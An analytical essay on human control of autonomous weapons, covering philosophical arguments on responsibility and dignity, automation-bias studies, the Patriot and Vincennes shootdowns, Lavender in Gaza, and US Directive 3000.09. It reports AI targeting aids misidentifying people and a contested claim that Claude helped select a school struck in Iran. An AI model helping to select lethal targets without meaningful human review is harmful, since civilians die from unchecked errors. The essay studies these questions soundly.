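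- Better models can predict how much damage a bomb will do around its target.
- Automatic targeting can make weapons more accurate, so that forces need fewer of them and can use smaller warheads.
- Robots can scout ahead of a patrol, and guns can shoot down mortar shells, so soldiers have less need to fire back at once.

The first three work just as well if a person approves every strike. Most of the paper's examples of automatic targeting are weapons that home in on a target an operator has already chosen. One exception is the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, a bomb whose submunitions detect and attack individual armoured vehicles. The paper has no example of a weapon that picks out and kills a person on foot without human approval. This makes it weak evidence that removing human approval can spare civilians, though it is good evidence that automation can.

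Asaro gives Arkin a similar answer. If a machine could tell fighters from surrendering men better than any soldier, the army could use it to advise the person who decides. A remote operator isn't in danger either, so he would have the drone's main advantage anyway. However, distance has drawbacks too, and Arkin worries about "numbed killing" by drone crews who work half a world away from the people they kill.

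An army could also require the machine and a person to agree before an attack. Suppose the machine alone would wrongly attack 4 in 100 surrendering men, and a person alone would attack 10 in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both to agree would cut wrongful attacks to 4 in 1,000. If the person just accepts whatever the machine proposes, the rate stays at 4 in 100. The rule would lose some lawful targets, because either may hold back when the man is hostile, but it would preserve most of what Arkin hopes for. Its value depends on whether people actually form their own view, which is an empirical question.

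Asaro would require a human decision even if the machine performed better alone than with a human. He argues that the law imposes a duty to consider the lives at stake, and that only a human can carry out this duty. He compares it to a trial, where a defendant is entitled to have people weigh his case and not just to a statistically reliable verdict. The comparison is weaker in war, where soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters without considering each one's case. If the machine alone killed fewer innocent people, requiring human review would also lead to more innocent deaths. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, argues that such favourable accounts of autonomous weapons are too abstract and idealised, and that automated killing erodes moral restraint in the people who order it.

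The legal argument supports requiring a person to approve each strike when a target's status depends on what people are doing at that moment. It is much weaker for shots at missiles, which can't surrender. Even where the argument applies, approval may not be enough, because someone holding a rifle may drop it after the operator has approved the attack.

### Who answers for his death?

Suppose the man was surrendering and the drone killed him. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) describes a similar case in *Killer Robots*, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that the aircraft did not malfunction, that it understood the situation, and that it had reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

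Sparrow's main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks this is the least respect we owe our enemies, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then considers the three candidates for this responsibility.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted the risk. And if the machine learns from experience, it can act in ways its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow compares blaming them for this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

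Sparrow accepts that a commander can be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an officer who fires artillery answers for shells that land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it, and punishing him for the weapon's choices would be unfair.

Sparrow argues that we could hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires the capacity to suffer. If a machine could suffer in the relevant way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare us the loss of our soldiers. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but aren't mature enough to bear the blame themselves.

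The argument is valid for the machine Sparrow describes, but nobody has built one. Sparrow himself says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like other long-range weapons that can go astray. *Warfare* makes the same point about current weapons, describing them as tools that an operator has chosen to use. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that Sparrow's position rests on an incoherent idea. A supporter of that view could argue that a machine that makes real decisions is responsible for them, and that otherwise the people who built and used it are responsible. Sparrow's child soldiers are a fair reply, since a ten-year-old makes decisions without being fully responsible for them, though today's drones are much more like artillery shells than like child soldiers.

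On the opposing view, the officer who sent the drone to the trees is responsible for what it did there, because he chose the place and time and knew or should have known how well the drone recognises surrender. Arkin also holds that a human must always bear responsibility. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute commentary by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, says that under the American position, commanders, operators, and those who design or approve the weapons remain accountable.

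The doctrine of command responsibility, which people often invoke here, fits badly. It makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but a drone isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. Asaro fears that autonomous weapons could shield commanders for this reason. It's simpler to hold the officer responsible for his own decision to use the weapon there.

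That still leaves some deaths for which no one is to blame. A conviction for a war crime generally requires intent or, in some courts, recklessness. If the officer chose the area carefully and the drone had performed well in tests, he may have done nothing wrong, even though the drone killed a surrendering man. The same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake, and Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war. He objects to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. The less commanders know about what they are attacking, the more likely this becomes. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, attacking specific targets that the commander did not know about when activating the weapon.

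In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose to close the gap with a "blank check", by which a person of high enough standing would agree in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. Punishing that person would be less unfair because he volunteered. But this does little to help the dead man's relatives, who would learn whom to blame but not why the drone attacked. A recording might help explain the attack, and Heyns noted that robots can leave a digital trail, which could make them easier to scrutinise than soldiers. However, a drone that explodes on its target destroys any records it hasn't transmitted, and it can't transmit while jammed.

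Sparrow thinks that requiring approval for every lethal attack would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, but that the question of responsibility returns if the person relies on a machine's description of the situation. If the drone's software labels the man "rifleman, aiming" and the operator approves on that basis, it is unclear how much the operator is to blame. Asaro is also wary of approval in name only. He considers it irresponsible to design a system that denies the operator enough time, training or information, which leaves the operator there mainly to take the blame.

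So the responsibility argument mostly supports human control in the looser sense, where an identifiable commander understands the weapon, limits where and when it operates, and answers for the result. Approving each strike makes responsibility easier to trace but isn't strictly necessary. The argument would support a ban only on machines as independent as the one Sparrow imagines.

### What the drone cannot understand

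Now suppose the man was waving to a friend, not surrendering. The drone correctly classified him as an enemy fighter and killed him lawfully, and an officer accepts full responsibility. The first two arguments give little reason to object, but many people still feel that something is wrong.

They argue that anyone who kills a person ought to be able to grasp what they are taking away. A machine can't, because it has no idea what a life is. Letting it select and kill someone therefore wrongs that person, even if a soldier in its place would also have fired. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) quotes Heyns as saying that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. Symons's *Banning killer robots* quotes Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who says that the weapons' algorithms would turn lives into numerical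 values and reduce people to objects. She applies this to soldiers as well as civilians.

Asaro, too, appeals to dignity. Kahn (2022) cites him as a clear example of "Prohibitionism", the view that it is unacceptable for an automated system to decide to take a human life. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, holds in *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) that humans must keep control over weapons and the use of force for ethical as well as legal reasons. It is most concerned about weapons that target people, and since 2021 it has called on states to ban them.

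But armies have long killed people without thinking about them as individuals. An artillery crew shelling the trees, or a bomber crew several kilometres above, may not know that the man exists. A shell can't understand his life any more than a drone can, so it's hard to see why being killed by a shell would wrong him less. If artillery is acceptable, the drone may be too.

Landmines are the easiest of these comparisons to answer, because many opponents of autonomous weapons think mines also wrong people in this way. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that using anti-personnel mines shows a profound disrespect for human life because nobody takes responsibility for who is killed. Most states have banned such mines, though mainly because they maim civilians long after wars end.

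A defender of the dignity argument can say that with artillery and bombs, a person has decided to attack whoever is in that place at that time. But an officer who sends a drone to the trees has made almost the same decision. If anything, his attack is more selective, because the drone spares people who don't match its description of an enemy soldier. The drone differs from a shell in that its software has measured the man, matched him to a category, and attacked him because of the match. Some people find this more degrading than an unaimed shell, but others would rather face the drone.

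Another possible difference is mercy. A soldier who sees the man may decide not to shoot even when the law allows it, while a drone will do this only if someone programmed it to. That is some advantage when the man's behaviour is ambiguous. But soldiers also kill surrendering men out of revenge, so he isn't necessarily safer with a human. The dignity argument therefore has to be about how he is treated, not his chances of survival.

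Philosophers disagree about whether this argument succeeds. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of enemies. But he admits that if the weapon is only a means that soldiers use to kill, the case depends partly on convention, as the treatment of the dead does. Societies honour corpses differently, but defying the local custom is still an insult. Sparrow thinks this foundation is weaker than critics often claim, but strong enough to justify prohibiting the weapons. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the distinction between these weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

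If respect is a matter of convention, whether using these weapons is disrespectful depends on what people regard as an insult, and that could change as they get used to the weapons. Sparrow's version of the argument therefore gives a reason for a ban now, but perhaps not for a permanent ban.

The argument is stronger outside war. Heyns called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity." Police must judge each person by what he is doing and use lethal force only as a last resort, whereas an army may target enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers. The man with the raised hand falls somewhere between these cases. If he is surrendering, whether anyone may kill him depends on what he is doing at that moment, not just on which army he belongs to.

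If the dignity argument works, it supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a Human Rights Watch statement to the Geneva talks, Docherty asked for prohibitions to cover such weapons. The argument does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles. Tanks are a harder case, because a weapon that targets only the vehicle still kills the crew.

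Approval of each strike could also meet the objection, but only if the person considers the man being targeted rather than just confirming a label on a screen. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that some arguments based on moral duty rather than results support particularly restrictive readings of meaningful human control.

### The same mistake in every drone

A soldier who misreads a raised hand kills one man, but if a drone's software misreads it, every drone with that software may do the same. Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, raises this concern in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Complex software contains errors that its makers haven't found, and all copies share them. Weapons that act without human approval can repeat an error until somebody notices and stops them. A person who has to approve each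 strike gets a chance to notice the error at the first one.

The danger can be large even if the software is as accurate as soldiers on average. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot 2 in 100 surrendering men, for various reasons. The software also wrongly shoots 2 in 100, but only because it can't detect a white cloth against fresh snow, and 2 in 100 surrenders happen in fresh snow. If 100 men surrender in one day along the whole front, soldiers would shoot about 2 of them, but the software would shoot all 100 if fresh snow covered the front that day.

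| | Soldiers kill | Drones kill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary day | About 2 | 0 |
| Day of fresh snow | About 2 | 100 |

A tester who looked only at the average would rate the soldiers and the software equally, and one who tested only in summer would conclude that the software was perfect.

Errors of this kind are hard to eliminate before a war. Asaro quotes an earlier article in which Scharre warned that even relatively sophisticated algorithms can fail in situations they weren't designed for, such as those caused by bad weather, broken communications or an adapting enemy. Enemies may also interfere deliberately. Gizmodo's *Autonomous Killing Machines Are More Dangerous Than We Think* lists hacking, manipulation and design failures among the risks in Scharre's report. If soldiers learn that a drone never attacks a man with a raised hand, some will raise a hand while they advance. The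 programmers may respond by making the drone less likely to treat a raised hand as surrender, and then it will kill more people who really are surrendering.

People can share an error too. A false rumour that the enemy is faking surrenders could lead a whole battalion to shoot men with raised hands. A known error is also easier to correct in software, because engineers can fix every copy at once, while officers have to persuade soldiers one unit at a time. But a rumour usually takes time to spread and some soldiers will ignore it, whereas every drone has the faulty software from the start.

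It may be possible to control the risk without approving each strike. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* points to the American military's joint weapons reviews and to reliability engineering, which it would apply to both crewed and autonomous weapons. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, argues that governments should focus on reducing attacks on the wrong targets instead of on human control as such. It recommends a set of practices that together act as a safety net. Asaro is more doubtful, and said in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) that nobody knows how armies will test these weapons or how reliable they will be.

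Limits on area, time and the number of attacks don't depend on finding the error beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet of drones attacks 60 people an hour and a fault makes 1 in 10 of these attacks wrongful, causing 6 wrongful deaths an hour. If commanders take five hours to discover the fault, 30 people die wrongly. If reviewers look at every proposed strike and reject half of the wrongful ones, but nobody discovers the fault for five hours, 15 die wrongly. If the fleet must instead stop after 20 attacks until someone has reviewed the results, about 2 die wrongly before the review. In this example, the limit prevents more wrongful deaths than approval does.

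The result changes if the reviewers are more observant or if the review after 20 attacks is poor. A reviewer who sees three men in a row with white cloths in the snow might work out the problem and ground the fleet within minutes. A review afterwards may find nothing, since the drones have destroyed themselves and nobody was watching the men they killed. An army can also use both methods. If reviewers reject half of the wrongful strikes and the fleet must stop after 20 proposals, the expected number of wrongful strikes falls to 1.

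Scharre recommends keeping humans in the loop, according to Gizmodo. His argument also supports looser control that limits how many attacks can happen before a person checks the results. The argument doesn't require a ban, and it applies only weakly to a single drone with one warhead. The case for approving every strike is strongest for large fleets that attack people in changing conditions, because a limit alone would still allow mistakes before the first check.

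## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

Requiring approval for each strike prevents a mistake only if the approver notices that something is wrong. Officers did notice with some false nuclear alarms. But people are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt, and to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when its record justifies trusting it.

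### Three aircraft

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery queried the plane electronically and got no reply identifying it as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide. Believing a missile was coming at them, they fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

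Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the software's criteria for such missiles were very broad and that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the full picture of the airspace. The ministry also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

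On 2 April another Patriot mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White. By some accounts nobody chose to fire; an officer ordered the launchers to be ready without realising that the battery was in automatic mode. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and was made easier by a habit of defaulting to the automatic settings.

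On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew misreported data that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded correctly. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Aegis recorded a climbing aircraft broadcasting a civilian code. But an operator reported a military code, and others called out falling altitudes, so the captain believed an F-14 fighter was diving at his ship. According to the US Navy's inquiry, he decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat.

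Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat this as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. That goes further than the inquiry, which found that Aegis had correct data but not that it reported the plane as an airliner. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the plane was climbing. The crew seem to have misread the system under stress more than they distrusted it.

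The Vincennes's captain had nearly four times as long as the Patriot crew to decide whether to fire, and still made the wrong decision. More time might have helped the Patriot crew, but they had little to check the software's classification against.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to a machine by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the plane hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer.

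The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers randomly varied whether it was correct and whether participants heard that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. One of the nine versions had no recommendation.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Holding other factors constant, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

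However, switching is not a mistake when the advice is right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model estimates 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

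Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would be a serious drawback of human review. The real figure is probably much lower. The paper says this analysis covers only rounds where the AI's advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, so we would expect about 524 easy rounds with advice in total. The analysis covers 516, so it must include nearly all of them. Many of the "rejections" were therefore probably cadets keeping a correct first answer that matched the AI's advice.

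The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but military training may not have caused it. The cadets were better at recognising the planes in practice, with 77% correct against 52% for the public, although the statistical model adjusts for this. They also took the test three years after the public did, when people had more experience with AI. The experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

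Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference among 558 people, mostly students and online volunteers. In each trial, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they decided whether to fire a missile.

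When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. Its appearance mattered little, since people reversed their answers 65.1% of the time even when a machine gave its verdict in a text box.

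The two teams count errors differently, but that can't explain a gap as large as 8% to 58%. A more likely reason is that the cadets could compare the plane with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second. Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had also been more confident in it beforehand, at about 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. This evidence suggests that people are better at resisting bad advice when they can check it.

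A robot's advice can sway cadets too. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets spent three months in a simulated command centre with either a human or a robot adviser. They then chose among five ways of trading soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their choice, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measured persuasion rather than error. But the dilemma resembles the legal judgment of proportionality, for which commanders also have no formula to check advice against.

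More reliable machines may be harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has seen the machine get 500 targets right in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

### Lavender in Gaza

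The best-known allegations about hurried approval concern Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants (cited by Democracy Now!). One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male (quoted by Longreads, 2024).

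According to Ynetnews, the sources also said the military approved Lavender for extensive use after checking a random sample of its results and finding them 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. That figure would not include neighbours and relatives killed in a strike on someone the software had identified correctly.

Checking whether the target is male would catch very few of these errors. If the software confuses a male teacher with a male fighter who has the same name, the teacher passes the check. A longer review wouldn't help much either if the officer saw only the same data.

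The Israeli military denies this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military also told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible to attack.

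The accounts conflict more on what Lavender does than on how people used it. Even if Lavender is a database that combines many sources, it can still lead an officer to a name, and a rule requiring independent checks doesn't show how carefully a tired officer carried them out. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the results to the level of confidence Israeli commanders chose to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a London defence think tank, acknowledges that outsiders can't settle the matter without full access to the military's systems. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous source, so it is weak evidence of how officers across the military behaved.

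Reviewing all 37,000 names at that speed would have taken about 206 hours, or roughly a month for one person working seven hours a day. At five minutes per name, it would have taken about 3,080 hours.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States has used AI to find targets on a larger scale in its war against Iran. The Maven Smart System, Pentagon software that combines image recognition with other data, reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues say it helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, cites reports that Maven included Anthropic's AI model Claude.

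Before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 were presumably doing work that software does well, but some might also have noticed a mistake.

On the war's first day, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Iranian media reported 175 deaths, most of them children. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) calls it increasingly certain that Claude identified the school as a target. It cites no official inquiry, only a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is "far more worrying". These sources are not enough to blame AI for the strike. A group of senators wrote to Hegseth on 11 March about targeting in Iran. ARI considers it unclear whether analysts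 can assess the system's recommendations and step in. Nobody outside the military can judge how well human approval worked without figures for how long reviewers took and how many proposals they rejected.

### How much review is worth

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, matching the 10% error rate that Abraham's sources gave for Lavender. A careful reviewer rejects 70 of the wrong targets and, by mistake, 45 of the right ones. A hurried reviewer rejects 20 of the wrong targets and 9 of the right ones. The rejection figures are invented.

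| | No review | Hurried review | Careful review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong targets struck | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Right targets struck | 900 | 891 | 855 |
| Total strikes | 1,000 | 971 | 885 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 10% | 8.2% | 3.4% |

Both reviewers are "in the loop", but the hurried one prevents only 20 wrongful strikes, while the careful one prevents 70. Careful review also lets 45 lawful targets escape, at least until somebody looks at them again.

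The percentages understate the difference if speed also increases the number of strikes. Suppose the careful reviewer takes five minutes per target and the hurried one takes 20 seconds. In the 83 hours the careful reviewer needs for 1,000 targets, the hurried one gets through 15,000. If the software can supply that many targets at the same error rate, hurried review leads to 1,200 wrongful strikes and careful review leads to 30.

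Better software would also make a larger share of the reviewer's objections mistaken. If only 10 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and the careful reviewer is as good as before, she catches 7 of the wrong ones but also rejects about 50 of the 990 right ones. Nearly nine in ten of her objections would be mistaken. Her commander might reasonably start to ignore them, and she might stop objecting, even though each of the 7 catches prevents an attack on a wrong target.

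### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, its operator can take the blame despite having had little real control, while the technology and the organisation behind it keep their reputation. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A hurried reviewer can end up in the same position when a strike goes wrong.

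One of her examples is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, then had to deal with confusing instruments. Much of the public discussion focused on their errors and less on the automation that had left them out of practice.

An officer who approves targets every 20 seconds could be in the same position. He has formal authority over every strike, but he sees little beyond the machine's summary, and his superiors want more targets. "They were always pressuring us," an Israeli intelligence officer said of the demand for targets, according to Ynetnews. If he approves an attack on the wrong house, it will be recorded as a human decision.

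The operator doesn't always take the blame. The US Navy disciplined nobody for shooting down Iran Air 655. But Elish's idea is a good reason to look beyond the individual reviewer. Kahn and colleagues argue that senior officers are at fault if they write official procedures telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Küsters and Conradie blame incentives and political pressure more than the software, because incentives and pressure can make real control improbable even when people have the formal power to veto each target.

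### Making review work

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would exempt time-critical defences, such as guns that shoot down missiles. The rule would stop armies from fielding weapons that leave operators no time to decide. But five seconds is less than the 10 seconds that Horowitz and Kahn allowed for judging some pictures of a plane, the 20 seconds that Lavender's critics consider a rubber stamp, and the minute or so that the Patriot crew had.

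A legal minimum review time can also become the usual one. Commanders are most likely to waive the minimum when they are in a hurry, which is when reviewers make more mistakes. The operator may be looking at another screen when the five seconds run out, so a strict approval requirement would also have to make the weapon hold fire until he answers.

Independent evidence would probably help reviewers catch mistakes more than a few extra seconds would. A reviewer could examine the drone's video or a separate intelligence report before seeing the software's label. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they receive AI advice, or showing it only on request. Answering before seeing the advice is not enough by itself, because their own participants did so and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Under a stricter rule, a reviewer who first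 judged a target to be civilian could not approve the strike after seeing contrary advice from the machine unless a second person, who hadn't seen that advice, agreed to the strike. This rule would let some lawful targets escape, and it would fail if both reviewers relied on the same faulty intelligence.

Workload limits counter the temptation to shorten reviews. If each reviewer may handle at most 12 targets an hour, a commander who wants 120 reviewed an hour needs ten reviewers. Such a cap is easier to enforce than an instruction to be careful. It is hardest to keep during a major offensive, when commanders have the most targets and the fewest spare officers.

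Training is cheaper, and the West Point results give some reason to think it works. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively, so they paid attention to the quality of the source. The Patriot crew's training had not included practice with false alarms. Crews could get that practice from exercises in which the software sometimes presents a wrong identification as certain, as Patriot's did with the Tornado.

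Armies could also test reviewers while they work. Airport security services insert fictional weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they miss. A military could mix targets it knows are wrong into the queue, with a safeguard so that nobody can strike them. If reviewers approved 80 of every 100, commanders would know that the approval step was catching only a fifth of those errors.

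## What do national rules require, and how have they changed?

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though news reports often suggest that it does. The Congressional Research Service notes in its primer that the United States does not prohibit the development or use of autonomous weapons. The main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows weapons that pick their own targets.

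In 2026 the US military revised its targeting doctrine to prepare for AI that initiates actions, President Trump ordered an update of the Directive, and a Senate committee voted to write parts of it into law. By early December Congress had not passed the bill, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the Directive on 21 November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its guidelines were meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The main concern was accidents, so most of the text deals with how the Pentagon designs, tests and buys weapons.

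Suppose the Army wants a munition that circles over an area and dives on any enemy radar it detects. Before formal development starts, three senior officials must approve the project: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. Testers must then try the munition in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and who might switch on decoy transmitters beside a block of flats. If the software later changes how the munition operates, perhaps because it learns from new data, they must test it again. The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, and the Army must teach commanders what the munition can and cannot do. Before units receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

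These officials approve the weapon, not its strikes. The human-judgment rule also mainly governs design. It requires that the munition *allow* people to exercise appropriate judgment. A commander could exercise that judgment entirely before launch, as long as he uses the munition with appropriate care and obeys the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Mako and Al-Thani describe a stricter standard than this in their Lieber Institute commentary, writing that in practice commanders and operators must be able to understand the system, intervene, and override it when necessary. That may be good practice, but the Directive also covers weapons that nobody can call back after launch, such as fire-and-forget missiles. Their example of the rule's flexibility is closer to the Directive's text. They say a gun defending against drones in a high-threat area may need less real-time human input than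 a loitering munition over a city.

The Directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons from the senior review if they defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. The Phalanx gun qualifies, and Bullfrog probably would too if marines let it shoot down drones by itself while they watched. Bullfrog would need senior approval before it could select and fire at people by itself.

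The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". That term has no fixed meaning, and many new weapons could qualify during a war. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of every waiver, which at least makes waivers harder to use quietly.

The last revision, in January 2023, changed little. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) described the core of the Directive as unchanged and attributed the revision to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment. One practical change extended the exemption from senior review to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships.

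### The January memo

In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon announced that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

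This is probably wrong if it means the requirement no longer applied. The requirement is in the Directive, and leaving it out of a memo on AI strategy doesn't repeal it. American delegates in Geneva restated the same standard in March, and the Congressional Research Service still listed it as a requirement in a primer updated on 26 March. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive, so he evidently regarded it as still in force.

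Human Rights Watch has a better case if the claim is about priorities. It describes the memo as putting faster adoption of AI first. An official who reads that priority and hears nothing about human judgment could reasonably conclude that delay will hurt his career more than a cursory review will.

### Targeting doctrine and the order to update the Directive

In April the military approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June, in an article NDTV carried under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine isn't classified, but the public can read only the 2018 edition.

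A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It envisages a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the action is a strike, the human would be on the loop. But targeting involves many actions short of firing, such as sending a drone to take a closer look at a truck, and few people would object if software initiated those. A second passage is harder to read as covering only such actions. It says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

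They also acknowledge that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas, and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine doesn't include. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision came from a multi-year process, so the present administration may have had less influence on it than its date suggests.

Doctrine guides commanders and staff officers but can't override a directive, so a unit that wanted a completely autonomous weapon after April still needed the senior officials' approval or an exemption. The new chapter is better evidence of what military planners expect than of what the rules permit.

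The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, could change the rules. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the Directive and told it to review the Directive every year after that. If the Pentagon did change the Directive, a 2023 law required it to notify the defence committees within 30 days but did not require a public announcement, so the committees may know of changes that have not been publicly reported.

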